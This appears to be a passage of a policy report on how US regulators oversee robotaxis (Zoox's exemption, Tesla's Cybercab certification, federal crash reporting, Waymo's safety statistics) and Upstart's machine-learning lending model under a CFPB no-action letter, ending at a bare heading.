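Zoox certified its vehicle on 30 June 2022. NHTSA sent its special order in September, received the reply in November, and opened a formal inquiry, called an audit query, on 3 March 2023. NHTSA (2023) said the inquiry would examine whether Zoox had relied on its own test procedures or on decisions that certain standards did not apply. The inquiry then covered one vehicle.

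Staff later inspected two of the cars, and in December 2024 the agency gave Zoox a report listing several apparent failures to meet the standards. Zoox still did not concede in its *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025), dated 5 June. It maintained that it had certified the cars in good faith on a reasonable reading of the standards, and said it was applying "in order to resolve this matter". It also wrote that it understood it could keep its cars on public roads while NHTSA considered the request.

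NHTSA granted Zoox a demonstration exemption on 4 August 2025 and closed the inquiry, which by then covered 64 vehicles. Zoox had to cover or remove every statement that the cars met all federal standards, but the closing document (NHTSA, 2025) contains no penalty. Between the inspection report and the exemption, NHTSA had let Zoox run cars that federal inspectors thought were non-compliant. This was enforcement discretion, though NHTSA never announced it as a policy.

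The closing document describes Zoox as "an outlier in the industry" for certifying itself when it could have sought an exemption. Nuro, which makes small driverless delivery vehicles, had asked first and received an exemption in 2020. But the exemptions available in 2022 were a poor fit for Zoox. NHTSA had been granting demonstration exemptions only to imported vehicles, 347 of them from 2016 to 2024, and did not open that programme to American-built cars until April 2025. The agency has also acknowledged that its commercial exemption process, designed for conventional cars, was poorly suited to handling applications for driverless ones on time. According to CBT News, General Motors cited regulatory uncertainty as one reason for ending work on the Origin, its own car without manual controls.

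The demonstration exemption let Zoox carry the public but not charge fares. The conditions in NHTSA (2025) limited the speed to 25 mph in San Francisco and 45 mph around Las Vegas, banned driving in heavy rain, fog or strong wind, and allowed no more than 50 cars to operate at once until Zoox had reported on a full month. Zoox had to notify the agency of a crash or injury within one business day and report each car's mileage every month, a measure of exposure that the inquiries into FSD lacked.

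### The commercial exemption

On 22 August 2025, less than three weeks after it got the demonstration exemption, Zoox applied for permission to charge fares. NHTSA published the application in March 2026 and received 120 comments. According to the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption*, the statute offers four grounds for an exemption, and Zoox chose one based on equivalent safety. The company had to show that its car was at least as safe overall as one that meets every standard, and that the standards prevented it from selling that car. NHTSA also had to find that the exemption served the public interest.

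In its comment, TTD (2026), a federation of transport unions, asked NHTSA to require agency approval for any change in where and when the cars operate, as well as data on malfunctions and remote interventions. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours lighter regulation, supported using the exemption process because the standards assume a human operator.

NHTSA announced the grant on 30 July 2026, just over 11 months after the application. The exemption runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028 and covers parts of eight standards, including those on brakes, wipers, lights and rear visibility (NHTSA, 2026). Zoox may put up to 2,500 vehicles into service in each of the two years but cannot sell any of them to the public.

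Beyond those fixed terms, NHTSA controls the service through operational authorisations, letters that set out how the cars may operate. A company can ask for wider limits as its technology matures, and the agency places each letter in a public docket. *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, by the law firm Baker Donelson, describes the main conditions.

- Trained remote assistants must be available at all times. They must work from the United States, according to Carrier Management (2026).
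- The cars may not drive in bad weather or carry children under eight on their own.
- Zoox must tell NHTSA about major software and hardware releases. It must also report monthly on events such as lane departures, traffic citations and occasions when the automated system disengages.
- After an incident, Zoox must supply crash data, video and police reports within set periods.
- NHTSA can change, suspend or revoke the authorisation, and can order the whole fleet to stop if it sees an imminent safety risk.

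The finding of equivalent safety is narrower than it may seem. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) quotes NHTSA as saying that no performance requirements exist for an automated system that replaces a human driver, and that it had no authority to demand a higher level of safety when deciding on an exemption. The agency could compare the robotaxi's stopping distance with that of a car with a pedal, but it had no standard for judging whether the software stops for a child in the road. Its control over the software comes from the conditions attached to the grant. Jonathan Morrison, the agency's administrator, said NHTSA could withdraw the exemption if it saw major safety problems.

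### The Cybercab

Tesla certified the Cybercab as compliant with all applicable standards instead of applying for an exemption. It began commercial rides in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026 with a small number of cars. NHTSA opened an audit query the same day, whereas it had opened its query into Zoox in 2023, eight months after Zoox's certification.

NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) estimates the number of vehicles at 1,000 and states that the inquiry will examine the process and data behind the certification. As with Zoox, the agency will consider how far Tesla relied on its own decision that certain standards did not apply.

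On 10 September, NHTSA followed with a special order containing 21 requests, which Tesla had to answer with an affidavit from a responsible officer. The agency asked how a car without a pedal meets the foot-control requirement, and demanded any evidence that the car fails a standard, including results from tests that Tesla considered invalid. Its questions also went beyond Zoox's argument. According to Carscoops' *NHTSA Wants Tesla To Explain What Made Cybercab Street Legal* (2026), the agency asked whether a person could drive the car with temporarily attached controls, and whether Tesla had counted those controls when it certified the car.

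If Tesla had certified the car with manual controls and removed them later, it could say that the car had a foot brake at certification. But federal law prohibits a manufacturer from disabling required safety equipment, so Tesla would have to explain how it could lawfully remove the controls before carrying passengers. The order does not establish that Tesla removed controls after certification.

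Tesla's answers were due on 30 September, but it asked for eight more weeks and got until 30 October. Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, reports that Tesla replied, and that the public version consists of one sentence: "The entirety of this file is confidential business information." The public therefore cannot see why Tesla considers the car compliant. NHTSA has the full reply and could still find a violation, accept Tesla's reasoning or steer the company towards an exemption. It had announced no decision by early November 2026.

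### What each route costs the firm and gives the public

Zoox got federal clearance to charge for rides more than four years after certifying its car. The regulator caused only part of that delay, since the company was still developing its service and also needed state permits. The exemption request took less than a year. The bigger drawback of an exemption now is that it limits a company to 2,500 vehicles a year. Elon Musk's plan depends on building Cybercabs by the millions, and the first million would take 400 years at that rate, so an exemption would let Tesla run a pilot service but not the business it wants.

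Certifying its own car let Tesla charge fares from the first day, with no cap, conditions or expiry date. The risk is that NHTSA finds the cars non-compliant. A manufacturer must normally recall and fix such cars, and adding a brake pedal would mean changing the hardware. The refit cost, *R* in the firm's sum, therefore looks very high, but NHTSA's treatment of Zoox suggests that the real cost may be lower. NHTSA found apparent violations in Zoox's cars and resolved them with an exemption, so the cars stayed on the road without pedals. Tesla could also ask for an exemption, but it would then have to accept the cap.

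Zoox's exemption involved an application open to public comment, though partly redacted, and came with published conditions, monthly reports to NHTSA and an end date. It also gave the agency the power to halt the fleet. Tesla's self-certification brought a new service to Austin sooner and could bring many more cars, which would benefit the public if they drive more safely than people do. But it gives NHTSA no special reporting terms or shutdown power. To stop the fleet, the agency would have to use the ordinary recall process, which Tesla can contest.

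Both companies keep much of their technical evidence secret. Zoox marked parts of its application and its answers to NHTSA as confidential, and the agency published redacted copies. Outsiders therefore have to trust NHTSA's reading of the full file to judge whether Zoox's robotaxi is as safe as an ordinary car.

### Rewriting the standards

NHTSA wants to remove the conflict by changing the rules. Its brake proposal would drop the requirement for hand- or foot-operated controls in vehicles that humans will never drive, but vehicles with manual controls would still have to meet the existing rules. The table compares the eight standards in Zoox's exemption with the planned rule changes listed in NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* (30 July 2026).

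| Standard | What it covers | Status of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| 103 | Windscreen defrosting and demisting | Proposed |
| 104 | Windscreen wipers and washers | Proposed |
| 108 | Lamps and signals | Announced, no proposal yet |
| 111 | Mirrors and rear view | Announced, no proposal yet |
| 135 | Brakes | Proposed |
| 201 | Protection of occupants who strike the interior | Announced, no proposal yet |
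| 205 | Window glass | Not listed |
| 208 | Protection of occupants in a crash | Announced, no proposal yet |

NHTSA expects that individual exemptions "may no longer be necessary" once it has finished changing its rules. A company that applies now could spend a year seeking permission it may soon not need, and would have to accept a cap and reporting duties, while one that launches without asking can hope the rules change before NHTSA acts against it. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) describes Tesla as betting that either its reading of the rules will survive scrutiny or Washington will change them in time. Tesla's engineering chief, Lars Moravy, told investors that the company had "a great relationship" with the agency's administrator. Given *Heckler v. Chaney*, outsiders would have little chance of getting a court to make NHTSA act faster against Tesla.

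NHTSA has tried to keep some of the incentive to comply. When it opened the Cybercab inquiry, it stressed that existing standards remain in force until it completes the new ones. A rewritten standard would also not automatically make the first thousand Cybercabs compliant, because a manufacturer certifies a car against the standards in force on the day it was made.

However, another change weakens that incentive. Commercial exemptions used to cover only vehicles built after the exemption took effect. An interim rule that NHTSA published on 31 July 2026 lets the administrator extend them to vehicles already built. This made sense for Zoox, which wanted to put its demonstration fleet of 105 cars into paid service. But it also means that a company can build vehicles before it asks for an exemption, without having to scrap or rebuild them.

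The rewrite would also remove one of NHTSA's ways of controlling driving software. A foot-brake requirement is a poor test of whether a computer can drive, but it forced Zoox to seek an exemption. As conditions of that exemption, NHTSA required remote assistants and monthly reports and reserved the power to halt the fleet. Without the requirement, a new company could put a car with no pedals on the road and accept none of those terms. The first federal performance standards for automated driving are still some way off. NHTSA is funding a three-year, $5 million consortium with an SAE affiliate to gather data for them.

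Baker Donelson reports that NHTSA imposed the reporting conditions on Zoox expressly to collect data for a national standard. If exemptions disappear before that standard exists, NHTSA may lose that data just as fleets grow. It could avoid that loss by requiring the same monthly reports from every driverless fleet. It sent Tesla its 21 questions under a general power to demand information from manufacturers, whether or not they have asked for an exemption.

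## Robotaxi crash reports: what public reporting showed and what it missed

NHTSA had used its general power to demand information well before it questioned Tesla about the Cybercab. In June 2021 it issued *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), which requires companies to report crashes that happen while software is driving. It served the order on 108 carmakers, technology firms and ride-hailing companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). NHTSA's purpose was to find defects, but the reports have become the only national record of robotaxi crashes, and researchers now use them for the broader purpose of judging whether software drives more safely than people.

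### Who must report, and how fast

Before the order, NHTSA relied mainly on quarterly reports that carmakers filed only after someone had made a claim or alleged a defect. Those reports did not identify which cars had automated driving, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*.

The order applies to the companies it names, not to private owners. A company has to report a crash if its system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the impact, even if a person had taken over. The deadline starts when the company receives notice of the crash, which can be a customer complaint, a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not yet verified the facts. At first, companies had one day to report certain crashes and had to send an update on the tenth day, according to Hogan Lovells' *NHTSA issues Standing General Order requiring incident reporting for ADS and ADAS*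 (2021).

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) relaxed the deadlines for reporting crashes and stopped requiring reports of some minor ones. It took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs for three years from its issue in April 2025.

| What happened in the crash | Automated driving system (Levels 3 to 5) | Supervised driving system (Level 2) |
|---|---|---|
| A death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Within five days | Within five days |
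| A vehicle needed towing | Within five days | No report |
| Other damage above $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Damage up to $1,000, and the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Damage up to $1,000, and another vehicle hit the car | No report | No report |

NHTSA extended the reporting deadline from one day to five because the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff on call at weekends, even though the agency often took several days to follow up. Most companies also contacted NHTSA directly after a notable crash. The agency expects the changes to cut annual paperwork from 31,319 hours to 19,208. A company that fails to report fully and truthfully still faces the same daily fines as one that ignores NHTSA's other information requests.

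The $1,000 threshold brings the reports closer to what human drivers tell the police, but it makes the figures from before and after June 2025 hard to compare, so a fall in reports would not by itself mean that robotaxis had become safer.

NHTSA publishes the reports every month. Companies may ask it to withhold three fields as confidential business information: the software version, whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for, and the written narrative of the crash. The remaining fields, such as the car's speed and the object it hit, often don't show who caused the crash.

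### Why the order counts crashes but not miles

Companies do not have to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles drive. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* therefore warns that the published crash counts are not crash rates.

Leaving out mileage makes some sense given what NHTSA wanted the reports for. An investigator who suspects that a car fails to detect metal chains needs the reports of cars hitting chains, and can open an inquiry without knowing how far the fleet has driven. But without mileage, the reports can't show whether a fleet crashes more or less often than human drivers do.

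For Level 2 systems, even the crash counts are unreliable. Some carmakers receive crash data automatically from their cars, while others learn of a crash only if the owner tells them that the software was on. A carmaker with better data collection can therefore appear to have more crashes than its competitors. Robotaxi companies run their own fleets and record almost everything, so their counts are much more complete.

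### State permits in California and Texas

States' authority over drivers extends to computers that drive. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits in three stages, for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment to the public. A company that wants to charge passengers also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission.

Since 2014, California has required companies that test self-driving cars to report crashes involving death, injury or any property damage, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. The state's DMV also collects mileage from test fleets, which drove more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025, according to *Robotaxi safety crash data 2026*. The test figures exclude Waymo's commercial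 service, which now accounts for most driverless miles in the state.

A 2017 Texas law allowed driverless cars without a special state permit and stopped cities from adding their own rules. In 2025 the legislature required companies to obtain state authorisation before running a commercial service without a human driver. Applicants largely certify themselves, for example by declaring that their cars can obey traffic law and reach a safe stop if the system fails, but the state can suspend or revoke the authorisation. Tesla started its Austin service in June 2025, before the requirement applied.

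### Cruise: a report that left out the worst part

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), was Waymo's main competitor in San Francisco. In August 2023 California allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides across the city at all hours.

On 2 October a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard, but she ended up underneath it. It then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet, as Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) recounts. A human driver would probably have stayed put, knowing that someone was under the car.

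Cruise's first reports to NHTSA described the collision but not the dragging. The California DMV said Cruise had shown its officials video of the first impact but not of the pullover maneuver that followed, which the officials learned about from another agency. Cruise disputed this. On 24 October the DMV suspended the company's driverless permits, citing danger to the public and misrepresentation, and two days later Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide.

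The later penalties were modest. Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA for the incomplete reports, and $500,000 in a federal criminal case in which it admitted filing a false report. The injured woman received a settlement of roughly $10 million, according to *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026). GM closed the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing growing competition and the cost of expansion.

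The fines come to about $2.1 million, a trivial sum for a company of GM's size. Losing the permits did Cruise far more harm, because it ended the company's driverless service in San Francisco overnight, and NHTSA had no equally quick power. The case also shows a weakness in the crash order, which relies on the company's own account. The missing fact belonged in the narrative field, and the other fields alone would have described a robotaxi drawn into a crash by someone else's mistake. Officials learned the missing fact from another source.

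### Waymo: the firm that published its miles

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. It voluntarily publishes its mileage, and its crash reports are public under the order, so others can calculate its crash rate.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares the number of crashes they had with an estimate for human drivers over the same distance.

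| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |

Waymo estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. The serious-injury result is based on about three crashes, compared with 58 predicted by the benchmark.

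The estimate depends on Waymo's benchmark, which starts with police crash records and total mileage for passenger vehicles in the same counties and on similar roads, excluding freeways. Waymo then gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its own cars drive most, since crowded districts have higher crash rates. It also raises the human injury figure because people fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that last correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% below it.

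Waymo also counts vehicles in crashes instead of crashes. Suppose two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then collide. Together they had one crash in 200 miles, but each driver was in a crash after 100. A robotaxi company records a crash every time one of its cars is involved, so the comparable human rate is one per 100 miles. Police-reported crashes involve about 1.8 vehicles on average, so dividing human crashes by total miles driven makes robotaxis look almost twice as bad as they are compared with human drivers.

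IIHS published an independent comparison in July 2026, using federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024. It removed duplicates and incidents in which the software was off or no real crash had occurred, leaving 736 crashes. Researchers then judged from the damage and injuries whether an ordinary driver would have reported each crash to the police. They concluded that 22% would have been reported, and 64 of those involved a Waymo without a human driver. Over about 50 million miles, that is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, based on figures in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

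The reduction was 68% overall but varied a lot between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where it had driven few miles. Waymo's own figures show a 90% reduction in San Francisco, but for injury crashes over a longer period. Both results can be right, since a robotaxi might have many minor collisions and few serious ones.

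### What Waymo's critics say

Henry Liu, who directs the University of Michigan's Mcity research centre, told Zipper that he did not have enough information to say whether Waymo was safer than humans. He objected that the company decides what to release, and that most of its driving is on streets with limits of 35 miles per hour or less. Waymo answers the objection about roads reasonably well by leaving freeways out of its benchmark, and it publishes files that let others reproduce the results. The IIHS study also weakens the objection that there has been no independent check.

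Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, pointed out that Waymo's cars have no passengers for about half their miles in California. An empty car has nobody inside to injure, which lowers the injury rate even if the driving is no safer. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and airbag crashes also fell by 82%, so empty cars probably explain only a small part of the result.

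Waymo's numbers are based on a comparison with the average human driver, who may be drunk, tired or driving an old car. That makes them a fair way to judge whether replacing today's driving with robotaxis would reduce injuries. They do not show that Waymo drives better than a sober, attentive person in a new car, and no public data would allow the same calculation for that group.

Missy Cummings of George Mason University has also argued that safety claims need information about the remote staff who help the cars. Waymo says an outside auditor found its remote assistance consistent with industry practice. The crash record covers the cars and their remote helpers together, so it can't show how the software would perform if each helper looked after many more cars.

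### Crashes the company did not cause, and failures that were not crashes

Crash narratives describe how crashes happened, which crash rates can't show. Understanding AI read the reports on 78 Waymo crashes from mid-August 2025 to mid-March 2026 that caused an injury or an airbag deployment. In 48, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In 12, another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from a different direction, and in another 12, someone hit a moving Waymo. Two involved no contact with the Waymo, and four had mixed or unclear causes.

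Stopping in the wrong place was a more common fault for robotaxis than driving into things. In October 2025 a Waymo that was not cleared for freeways entered one by mistake and stopped in a lane just past the entrance. More than two minutes later, an SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo's safety comparison excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records also leave out vehicles that weren't touched.

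The order also misses dangerous driving that ends without a crash. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had been illegally passing stopped school buses, where children may be crossing. During a power cut in San Francisco the same month, many Waymos froze and blocked junctions. Neither type of failure has to appear in a crash report, and near misses don't change the injury rate.

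### Tesla in Austin: the narratives nobody could read

Tesla launched its Austin service with about a dozen cars, each with a human safety monitor on board. It reported 14 crashes in about the first eight months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Tesla was the only robotaxi operator to mark every crash narrative as confidential. It argued that publication would harm it financially because competitors could use the reports to assess its progress.

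After nearly a year, Tesla filed new versions without the redactions. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* includes all the narratives from July 2025 to March 2026. Most were favourable to Tesla. In six crashes the car was standing still when a bus, a pedicab or another vehicle hit it, and in a seventh an SUV rear-ended the Tesla as it crept forward at 2 mph. The software also made mistakes. It drove into a metal chain, clipped a trailer hitch and a tow truck, reversed into a pole, and hit a kerb while parking.

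The narratives also revealed that remote operators were driving in two of the crashes. In July 2025, a safety monitor asked for help because the car would not move. A remote operator took control and drove it over a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph, causing a minor injury. In January 2026, another remote operator drove a car into a construction barricade at 9 mph. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* notes that remote staff at other companies typically advise the software instead of driving the car. The federal data lists both as automated-driving crashes, and without the narratives nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA could have known that a person was driving.

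Speeding would not show up in this record unless it led to a crash. In September 2026 NHTSA received a petition, with links to three videos, alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) records that the agency opened a file on 9 October covering an estimated 1,000 Model Y and Cybercab vehicles, and lists no crashes or injuries. The agency must now decide whether to grant the petition and open an investigation.

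### Fourteen crashes in 800,000 miles

A February 2026 headline put the crash rate of Tesla's robotaxis at four times that of human drivers. According to *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026), Electrek had divided roughly 800,000 paid miles by 14 crashes to get one crash per 57,000 miles. Tesla estimated that human drivers go nearly four times as far between crashes.

Fourteen is a small number, and the same cars driving the same miles again might have had ten crashes or 19. Statisticians usually model such counts with the Poisson distribution, which describes how often independent events occur at a constant average rate. A 95% interval contains the averages that are reasonably compatible with the count. If the true average were 7.65 crashes, 14 or more would occur only 2.5% of the time. If it were 23.5, 14 or fewer would be equally rare. So the interval runs between

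800,000 ÷ 23.5 ≈ 34,000 miles per crash

and

800,000 ÷ 7.65 ≈ 105,000 miles per crash.

Even the better end of the interval is well short of the human figure of over 200,000 miles, so bad luck alone would not explain the gap. But the interval accounts only for chance, not for the fact that the two figures are based on different kinds of crash.

Tesla has to report a 1 mph scrape against a pole, while most people would never report one to the police. IIHS found that 22% of the whole industry's reported crashes were comparable with those in police records. If that share applied to Tesla, about three of its 14 crashes would be comparable, or one per 267,000 miles, slightly better than the one per 246,000 that IIHS found for human drivers. Tesla's true share may well be higher, since the IIHS figure comes from years when companies had to report even slighter bumps.

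Injuries allow a comparison that depends less on such judgements. Two of Tesla's crashes in this period injured someone, a rate of 2.5 per million miles, compared with Waymo's benchmark of 3.25 for human drivers in Austin. But with only two events, Tesla's true rate could be anywhere from 0.3 to 9 per million miles, or from about a tenth of the human benchmark to almost three times it.

Electrek's mileage estimate is also doubtful. It covers only paid miles, but the crash count includes crashes with no passengers in the car, so the real distance was probably longer. The crash count was wrong too, because it did not yet include the barricade crash of January 2026. The full record has 15 crashes by the end of that month, all with a safety monitor on board who may have prevented others. The evidence supports neither the "four times" claim nor any claim that Tesla's robotaxis are safer than human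 drivers.

### Deaths and the rule of three

A clean record, like that of FSD in the Netherlands, is weak evidence about deaths. Under the rule of three, an event that has not happened in *n* trials could still have a true rate as high as about 3/*n*.

The rule comes from finding the highest event rate *p* that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean record. The chance of no events in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

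At the US rate of about one road death per 80 million miles, a company would need 3 × 80 = 240 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its fleet does no worse. A calculation in the comments on Koopman's *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* rounds this to 300 million miles, which would take a fleet giving 50,000 rides a week about 20 years. By early 2026 Waymo was giving more than 400,000 rides a week, and it passed 270 million miles that June.

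By January 2026, Waymo had been involved in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, without being directly responsible for either. One was a seven-car crash in San Francisco. In the other, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a turning Waymo and was then hit by another car. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, calculated that Waymo's death rate per mile was higher than the American average.

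His calculation gives one death per 64 million miles, but with only two events, the interval runs from one per 18 million to one per 520 million. The calculation also repeats the unit problem described above. The American figure counts each death once against the miles of every vehicle on the road, while Waymo's count includes any fatal crash that involved one of its cars. If the seven vehicles in the San Francisco crash had belonged to different companies, each company would have recorded the same death.

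After two deaths, the 3 in the rule becomes 6.3, and showing that robotaxis are as safe as human drivers takes about 500 million miles. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison needs around 2 billion miles. Waymo drove roughly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, so at that pace it would need more than eight years to reach 2 billion. Waymo agrees that it does not yet have enough miles to draw conclusions about deaths alone.

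All of this assumes the driver stays the same, but Waymo's software changes often. Koopman suggests companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates. If Waymo did that every three months, it would have about 50 million miles per version. Even zero deaths over that distance could not rule out a death rate nearly five times the human one. No robotaxi company can therefore use death counts to prove that its current software is safe.

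Serious injuries are a more useful measure than deaths because they are more common. The human benchmark is 0.21 per million miles, so 14 million miles without one, about a month of Waymo's driving, would be enough to show parity. But serious injuries can predict deaths only if the two rise and fall together, and they may not. Liu suspects that robotaxi passengers wear seat belts less often, in which case the same collision would kill more of them.

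### What turned road use into evidence

Compulsory crash reporting mattered most, because without it Waymo could have chosen which crashes to count, and IIHS would have had no independent check on the company's results. The order also applied to Cruise, Zoox and many others, but IIHS could not calculate their crash rates because only Waymo disclosed its mileage. A company with a poor record has good reason to keep its mileage private, so voluntary disclosure will mostly come from companies with good records.

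Adding mileage to the public reports would take little effort, because robotaxi operators already know how far each car has driven, and NHTSA made Zoox report it monthly as a condition of its exemption. With monthly driverless miles for each city, researchers could have quickly checked whether the "four times" figure for Tesla had the right denominator. They would also need the crash narratives, because the remote-operator crashes could not be identified without them. NHTSA could refuse to treat a whole narrative as a trade secret, because its own instructions tell companies to keep confidentiality requests narrow.

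When the agency applied in 2026 to renew the data collection for three more years, it proposed reducing what companies have to file. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

State permits produced less data, but they let officials act on it. California took Cruise's driverless cars off its roads 22 days after the crash. One badly handled crash and an incomplete account of it were sufficient grounds, without a crash rate.

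## Upstart's lending model and the letter from the US consumer finance regulator

An unfair refusal of credit is harder for outsiders to detect than a robotaxi crash, which usually leaves a damaged car and a report. Applicants know only their own results, so they can't compare them with the lender's other decisions. Upstart, a Californian company, began using machine learning to judge applicants for personal loans in 2014, when nobody could say with confidence how to test such a model for discrimination. In 2017 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued its first no-action letter to Upstart and asked the company for data in return.

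Upstart runs a platform through which banks and credit unions lend. In its application to renew the letter, Upstart (2020) told the CFPB that its model used more than 800 variables and was trained on over nine million repayment events. The model uses education and work history as well as credit score and income. It predicts whether a borrower will default and whether they will repay early, which costs the lender interest. Those predictions determine whether the applicant gets a loan and at what rate.

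Upstart argues that credit scores predict repayment poorly for people with short credit histories, so banks turn away many who would repay. Its chief executive, Girouard (2021), told a congressional committee that a more accurate model approves more people, especially Black and Hispanic applicants. In 2021 Upstart's bank partners made 1.3 million loans worth $11.8 billion, according to the CFPB (2022).

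### The legal doubt

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which the CFPB implements through Regulation B, forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, religion, national origin, age and several other characteristics. A lender that refuses an applicant must also give its main reasons in an adverse action notice, which is hard when hundreds of variables interact in its model. Upstart (2021) told banking regulators that it used SHAP, which estimates how much each variable contributed to a model's output. In a 2022 circular, the CFPB confirmed that the notice requirement covers AI models (Assas, 2022, *Fintech Legal Report*).

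Discrimination was the harder question. Lawyers distinguish disparate treatment, in which a lender uses race or a close stand-in for it, from disparate impact, in which a neutral practice disadvantages one group without sufficient justification.

Suppose 10,000 white people and 2,000 Black people apply for loans. A model approves 5,000 of the white applicants (50%) and 800 of the Black applicants (40%). The adverse impact ratio is the Black approval rate divided by the white one:

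0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.80

A low ratio is not illegal in itself. The lender can defend the model by showing that it serves a legitimate business need, such as predicting who will default. But the lender may be breaking the law if it refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative, which is another model that would meet that need about as well with a smaller gap.

Suppose the lender drops a few variables, retrains the model and approves 4,950 white applicants (49.5%) and 900 Black applicants (45%). The ratio of Black to white approval rates rises to 0.91, while the share of loans that default rises from 6.0% to 6.1%. Whether the lender must switch depends on whether 6.1% is close enough to 6.0%. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the test was whether the business need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by other means, but no court or agency had put a number on that. Upstart told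 the CFPB that regulators expected lenders to run statistical tests but would not define which results would be a problem.

### What the CFPB promised in 2017

In the letter, the CFPB official D'Angelo (2017) told Upstart that staff had "no present intention to recommend" enforcement or supervisory action against it under the Act over its model for ordinary unsecured loans. The promise lasted three years, but staff could revoke it at any time for any reason. Like the letters under the CFPB's 2025 policy, it left open whether the product was legal and did not bind courts or other agencies. It also did not bind the Bureau itself, and staff could recommend action over Upstart's past conduct if the company broke its commitments.

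In *CFPB's First No-Action Letter* (2017), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine called the benefits of the CFPB's policy a "slender reed". The firm also noted that the CFPB had said it would not issue letters for established products, although Upstart was already running its platform when it applied. The letter therefore reduced the legal risk of a product that people were already using, and Upstart later described it as very valuable for that reason.

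In exchange, Upstart had to report quarterly, under a confidential compliance plan, on the applications it received, how it decided them and how it limited the risk to consumers. It also had to compare its model's decisions with those of a traditional model, and check whether people in different groups with the same predicted risk defaulted at the same rate.

### "27% more approvals"

The first public results came in August 2019. *An update on credit access and the Bureau's first No-Action Letter* (Ficklin and Watkins, 2019) reported that Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model and that approved borrowers' interest rates were 16% lower on average. Upstart later told the CFPB that its 2018 rates were 3.57 percentage points lower. If both figures describe the same loans, the average rate was just under 19%, compared with about 22% under the traditional model.

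Applicants with middling credit scores (620 to 660) were approved about twice as often, and applicants under 25 were 32% more likely to be approved. Acceptance rates rose by 23% to 29% across all the racial, ethnic and sex groups that Upstart tested.

Upstart calculated all of these figures, and CFPB staff did not replicate them. In its announcement, Upstart introduced them with the words "According to the CFPB", although the Bureau had written that it was not endorsing the company.

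The comparison's one strength is that both models scored the same applicants, so differences between Upstart's customers and a bank's do not distort it. But Upstart also built the traditional model, using credit-score variables and a few others such as income and existing debt, and a bank's actual model may be better. The results also combine the effects of machine learning and the new data, so they cannot show whether education history, the most disputed input, improved anything.

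They also do not show that the model narrowed the gap between groups. Suppose a traditional model approves 40% of white applicants and 32% of Black applicants, and Upstart's model raises both rates by a quarter, to 50% and 40%. The adverse impact ratio, which is the Black approval rate divided by the white rate, is 0.80 under both models. Upstart's fair lending tests compared its model with the traditional one and found no disparity that its compliance plan required it to investigate further. A test that compared Black applicants directly with white applicants could still find a large gap.

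### Renewal in 2020 and an early end in 2022

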